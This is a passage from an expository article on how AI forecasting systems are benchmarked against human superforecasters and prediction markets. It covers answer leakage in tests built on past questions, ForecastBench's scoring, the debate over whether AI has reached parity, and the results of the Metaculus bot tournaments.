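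They calculated these dates from the scheduled closing date and skipped any that fell after the question had resolved. Calculating them from the actual resolution date would have leaked information about the answer, because a question that resolves early usually resolves "yes".

The system trailed the crowd by 0.024 on the first three dates and by 0.030 overall, so scoring only the final forecast would probably have shown a wider gap. However, harder questions should lower a model's accuracy as well as the crowd's, so the 6-point rise may understate how much AI had improved.

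### The claim of superhuman forecasting

On 8 September 2024, the Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported that it scored 87.7% on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the crowd. Two of the researchers, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, had also worked on Autocast. The bot was much simpler than Halawi and colleagues' system. It was OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to search for news, list reasons the event might or might not happen, and adjust for sensationalism in the press.

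On these figures, the bot at best tied with the crowd, since the margin of error on its score was 1.4 points. The word "superhuman" came from the further argument that crowds forecast better than nearly any individual, so a bot that matches the crowd does too. Even the tie depended on Platt scaling, a statistical adjustment for over- or underconfidence. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the adjustment improved the bot's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, compared with the crowd's 0.0952. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same adjustment.

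Leakage was the more serious objection. One of the test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A reader commenting on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the announcement's copy on the forum LessWrong, searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", limiting the results to before October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from 19 April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code checked when articles were last updated, but doubted that websites report this reliably.

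Danny Halawi, who had led the earlier study, then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. It scored 0.195 against the crowd's 0.141, only about halfway from 0.25 to the crowd's score. He also found that GPT-4o could report that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, although Phan and colleagues had assumed its knowledge ended that month. One of their test questions was about the speakership.

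Halawi's check was informal, and one commenter did not want to trust it until someone else had repeated it. Still, the bot made errors that seem inconsistent with superhuman skill. It gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30% before 2040, which is impossible because the second period includes the first. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) found that the bot treated unusual questions about Joe Biden's presidency as if they asked the familiar question of whether he was too old for the job. Metaculus offered to pay the running costs if the Center for AI Safety entered the bot in a live tournament.

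### How answers leak into a test

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, showed that search results can reveal later events even after researchers remove articles with the wrong date. In one example, a search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article may well be old, but a search engine would hardly have linked it to that date before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Similarly, if Israel attacks Iran, old articles that predicted an attack may rise in the rankings, and a model that reads them will seem to have foreseen it.

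Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a stored archive with a simple word-matching formula, which contains no information about later events. Autocast already did nearly this by searching a dated archive with BM25. But this kind of search often misses the best articles, as the hurricane example showed.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a test contains only resolved questions and one of them is "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be settled until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset. If those questions were otherwise of average difficulty, exploiting every one perfectly would have improved the system's Brier score by only about 0.007 (3.8% of 0.179), too little to change the main result. In PROPHET, another 2025 benchmark, the share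 was at least 10%. Autocast's test set also contains only resolved questions, so it can be exploited in the same way. Test designers can prevent this by including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Stated knowledge cut-offs are unreliable too. When Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its cut-off was November 2023, a month later than the official one, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, since in October the press had already discussed a possible visit. They advise using only events from at least a few months after the stated cut-off or, more safely, from after the model's release.

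Even without access to the answers, a model may find the crowd's forecast online and copy it, matching the crowd without any forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues propose giving models the crowd's forecast and measuring how much they improve on it.

They showed that these flaws make published scores hard to trust, but did not prove that the flaws had made any score too high. *ForecastBench* (2024) avoids leaked outcomes by asking only about events that have not yet happened. This means a long wait for results, so researchers have kept trying to make tests on past questions safe from leaks.

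### Replay benchmarks

Bench to the Future, a 2025 benchmark by Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, lets a model search a stored set of web pages as if it were still the forecast date. Four of its creators had written FutureSearch's critique of the claims of superhuman forecasting. The benchmark's successor, BTF-2, collects the pages for each question while it is still open, so they cannot contain the outcome.

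Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, point out a remaining leak in BTF-2, which its developers acknowledge. BTF-2 ranks the stored pages using live Google results, so pages that later events made prominent can rise to the top. It also requires planning, because someone must collect the pages before the answers are known.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) instead lets models search the live web through a filter, which checks each page against the question and its known answer. In one case, the filter blocked a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement because the forecast matched the outcome. Hiding correct predictions makes the test harder than real forecasting. Other replay systems include *FutureSim* (2026) and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026). *Forecast-Dojo* is for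 training models as well as testing them.

Training on past questions also causes a form of leakage. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and is then trained on a question about who will win the primaries before it. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model is trained to forecast only a short way ahead.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, FABench, combines a stored archive with live search. Its first release has 287 questions, posed as of 1 July 2026. The archive, which is searched with BM25, holds about 20 million news pages captured before that date, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. For pages from the live web, a language model that sees neither the question nor the answer judges whether the text was public before 1 July. It blocks any page that contains later information or whose timing is unclear. FABench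 also blocks known prediction-market sites so that models cannot copy the odds.

The reviewer blocked 16% of about 300,000 pages. When Wang and colleagues had it examine 3,087 pages again with more reasoning effort, it found later information in only 14 that it had previously passed. This suggests that the reviewer rarely missed such information, though the second check used the same model and may have repeated its mistakes.

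Searching for news improved the scores of all eight models that could use it. The best model's squared error was about 31% lower than that from always answering 50%, giving it a Brier score of about 0.17. On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket price, the leading models did about as well as the market, and three did slightly better. This sample is small, and all the questions share one forecast date, so a single surprise could affect many answers. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods for this reason.

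FABench's main advantage over Autocast is that researchers can generate a new set of questions once new models have trained on the answers to the old one. Software finds events, writes the questions and records the outcomes for any past date the archive covers, although the first release also needed some manual work.

The first release does not fully solve the cut-off problem, however. Most of the models came out after 1 July 2026, so the release fails Paleka and colleagues' safest test. Wang and colleagues argue that the models had not learned the outcomes, because without news even the best was only modestly better than always answering 50%. That makes widespread memorisation unlikely, but the models may still have remembered a few answers. A new set of questions dated after the models' release would remove this doubt.

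## Tests on open questions: ForecastBench and AI forecasters today

ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and six colleagues launched in 2024, includes only questions about events whose outcome nobody knows when the forecasts are due. Models therefore cannot remember the answers or find them in articles with the wrong date. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting methods, runs the benchmark and updates the scores every night as answers come in.

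### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench*, by Karger and colleagues, cites Autocast among the fixed question sets that go out of date once newer models have learned the answers. Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and Chen Yueh-Han, who co-wrote *ForecastBench*, had built the GPT-4 forecasting system of early 2024 with Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote Autocast. Philip Tetlock, another *ForecastBench* co-author, had helped lead the Good Judgment Project.

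Software collects new questions every night from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus, and the institute calls their questions "market questions". The other five supply data on subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and the US economy. The software fills in templates to turn this data into "dataset questions", such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

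The institute now releases 500 questions every two weeks, half of each kind, down from 1,000 originally. Developers get 24 hours to submit their models' forecasts, which is too little time for people to answer that many questions by hand. Karger and colleagues replaced Autocast's percentage accuracy with the Brier score, which penalizes overconfidence. They average the scores for each kind of question separately and give the two averages equal weight. While a market question is still open, they score it provisionally against the platform's latest crowd forecast.

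ForecastBench also recruited its own human forecasters, whereas Autocast had relied on crowd forecasts from forecasting platforms. In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered 200 of the questions, with the same deadline as the models. Each member of the public answered 20 questions in about an hour. The superforecasters had nine days, and an average of about eight of them forecast each question.

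The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096, the public's scored 0.121, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. The superforecasters' lead over the model was too large to be plausibly due to chance (p < 0.001).

Even this score overstated the model's forecasting ability, because its instructions included the market price from ten days before the deadline. The best model without these prices scored 0.136. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) later pointed out in *AIA Forecaster* that models would have done better on the market questions by repeating the price. The prices alone scored 0.097 on those questions, and the leading model scored 0.107.

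Half of the original 1,000 questions asked about two events at once, for example whether both would happen. Models handled these badly, and including them widened the superforecasters' lead over the best model to 0.054. This happened even though the researchers had calculated the human answers by treating the two events as independent, which probably made those answers less accurate.

### Comparing forecasters on different questions

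The superforecasters have answered only the July 2024 questions, while newer models answer newer ones, so comparing raw Brier scores would favour whichever group got easier questions. Since October 2025, the institute has used a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty.

For market questions on the main leaderboard, the estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, works through the superforecasters' score. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so they beat the market by 0.017 and their adjusted score was −0.017. The institute then adds the average difficulty of all the market questions, 0.077, to return to the usual scale, which gives 0.060.

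Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster part and a question part. If the same AI model scores 0.10 in one round and 0.15 in the next, the second round was probably harder by about 0.05, because the AI model's skill has not changed. AI models that take part in several rounds therefore let the institute compare forecasters who never answered the same question.

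GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions. On dataset questions, they can be compared only through the models that connect them, and each extra connection can add error. The method also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone, but difficulty may differ between people and machines.

Leaderboard scores are also comparable only if they come from the same date. In March 2026 the leaderboard switched to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues define as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and the difficulty of their questions had not changed. The index also depends on the average difficulty of the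 whole question pool, which had risen.

### From a clear human lead to likely parity

| Date | Questions | Best AI | Superforecasters | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 (unadjusted) | All | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | All | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.020 |
| January 2026 | All | 0.102 | 0.085 | 0.017 |
| April 2026 | Market only | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| August 2026 | Market only | 0.055 | 0.060 | −0.005 |

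The October 2025 figures come from Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* GPT-4.5 was the best model, and the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues presented the result as evidence in a disagreement between the forecaster Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year and would match top human forecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

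They also found that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied the market prices. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been given and were identical to them on 26 of 122 questions.

The institute then invited outside developers to enter systems that could use any tools. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two entries had reduced the gap to 0.017 by January 2026. One came from Elon Musk's company xAI, which let a preview of its Grok 4.20 model search the web, ran it eight times on each question and averaged the answers. The other, from the forecasting company Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. If the result is far from the market price, a language model reviews it and may change it. This review improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01.

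In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large about four times in ten. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values don't prove equality, because a test with too few questions can also miss a real difference. Cassi's system had also become the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

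Most forecasters had expected this to take longer. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

### The dispute over parity

The main critic is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* stressed the superforecasters' lead on market questions, where the best AI's Brier score was about 50% worse than theirs (0.059 against 0.039). Good Judgment considers these questions closer to its clients' problems than dataset questions, which suit a machine that can look up long data series. It also noted that developers can now train their systems for the dataset questions because the templates and sources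 are public.

Good Judgment had earlier used market questions to argue that humans forecast better than AI, but Cassi's lead in July undercut that argument. The company's *Not So Fast* replied that many market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. This is a reasonable complaint about the benchmark, but it also weakens the company's earlier argument, which relied on the same questions.

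Good Judgment's most important objection is that the human forecasts date from July 2024. AI developers can keep improving their entries, while the superforecasters cannot try again. The company also says the superforecasters worked "largely alone". That isn't quite right, because about halfway through the nine days Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss each other's forecasts and reasons. But they did not work in established teams, and Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, twice the study's average. A new test under the company's usual conditions might well produce a better human score.

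The institute had already acknowledged part of this in its July announcement. It warned that the statistical comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, that the ranking could change as more questions resolve, and that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It also promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, with new dataset questions and questions that call for a range of values. As of early December 2026, no results from that round seem to be public.

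Luck is another concern. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster from the February survey who observed that, with enough entries, one would eventually beat the human score by chance. In March 2026, for example, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, but by mid-April three had fallen below them. Cassi's result on market questions may also be partly luck. In April the best AI was roughly level with the market price. By August, Cassi's May entry was beating the market price by 0.022, a bigger jump than a year's progress at the institute's estimated rate.

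Dominus tested whether entrants' forecasts improve on the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Repeating the price that forecasters were shown would have scored about 70.9 on the Brier Index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. The institute's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it.

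The headline result is too harsh. Dominus says the test compares entries with the price forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate (0.077 against 0.084). Against the price forecasters were shown, fewer entries would have lost, and Cassi and the superforecasters would have won by more.

Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were also the only two to beat the due-date price when tested individually. Dominus argues that these results need no correction because other people had already singled out both forecasters. That argument is fair for the superforecasters, who were in the comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had ranked first on much the same data.

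When Dominus asked about the scoring rule, the institute replied that entrants on the main leaderboard have search tools, so the price on the due date is the right standard for them. Good Judgment had complained that nobody had explored whether the top systems just repeat market prices. The institute had reported in January that Cassi's system consults market prices, but if the system only copied them, it should not have beaten them by 0.022. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

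Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% would have had a squared error of only (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064, compared with 0 for the superforecasters, so a few such decisions can't establish who is better.

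### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater had claimed parity in November 2025. Their system, the AIA Forecaster, runs ten AI agents on each question. Each agent searches for news and uses the results to choose its next search. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to settle them. Finally, Platt scaling moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. A forecast of 70%, for example, becomes about 81%.

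On the July 2024 ForecastBench questions, a single agent scored 0.118, the average of ten scored 0.114, and the full system scored 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. These figures are higher than the original 0.096 mainly because Alur and colleagues counted every forecast equally, and most forecasts were on dataset questions. Under ForecastBench's equal weighting of the two kinds of question, the system scores about 0.094 and the superforecasters about 0.096. The system stayed ahead when the researchers applied Platt scaling to the human forecasts too. FutureSearch had found that the "superhuman" claim of 2024 lacked this check.

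The comparison has the advantage that people and the system answered the same questions. But the answers were known by 2025, so leakage was possible. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results contained later information. When they replaced the forecasts on the most suspicious questions with 50%, the score of a simpler version of the system worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. *AI forecasting in 2026* called this the most careful of the parity claims based on past questions, but did not accept it as conclusive.

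Alur and colleagues found that whether news helps models forecast depends on the search method, whereas the 2024 study had found no benefit. Letting agents choose their own follow-up searches improved the score from 0.123 to 0.114 (lower is better), while the weakest method, a few fixed searches, improved it only to 0.122. The benefit is also harder to see when a model is shown the market price, because the price already reflects much of the news.

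The system did less well against busier markets. Alur and colleagues collected 322 prediction-market questions on politics, economics and technology, all with at least 5,000 contracts traded, and forecast each on five dates. The market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126. An average of the two that gave the market two-thirds of the weight scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect. In a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 and the prices 0.111, but 64 markets were too few to show which was better. The larger test used 2025 models, so it may understate what current systems can do.

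### Metaculus's tournaments

The best evidence on current systems comes from Metaculus, which recruits people for each comparison instead of reusing old forecasts. Its tournaments compare AI bots with ten professional forecasters, whose answers it hides so that the bots can't copy them. The questions include numerical and multiple-choice ones, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of the professionals. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, to avoid choosing bots that were just lucky on the questions used in the comparison.

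For a yes/no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the right answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
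| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The bots made no clear progress against the professionals for a year, then almost closed the gap. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September, after Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large earlier leads in its reply to the institute. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the summer result on 1 December, with a p-value of 0.935 for the difference. The last interval in the table is an estimate from that p-value.

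As of December 2026, the best AI systems combined therefore forecast about as well as a team of excellent human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, though the summer interval still allows a modest lead for either side. Individual professionals kept more of an advantage over individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four of ten did so in the summer.

The spring tournament also provides a check on ForecastBench, because Cassi's bot took part. According to Metaculus, all ten professionals finished above it, which gives some reason to doubt that Cassi's system was already better than the best people. However, the differences were small compared with the margins of error, and Cassi submitted its leading ForecastBench entry in May, after the tournament's forecasting period had ended.

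Adding more bots to a team does not necessarily help. In the summer, a team of all 274 scored −12.1, far worse than the best ten. The design of a bot now matters more than it did. Metaculus enters simple bots that give a standard model a news summary and one set of instructions. One of them won the bot tournament in early 2025, but by spring 2026 none reached the top ten.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. On 20 August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged language models close to human performance, a year after writing that they could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose bot came third in the spring Cup.

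Some developers claim much more. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports one founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Even if this is true, it is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general, because people who lose money have less reason to talk about it.
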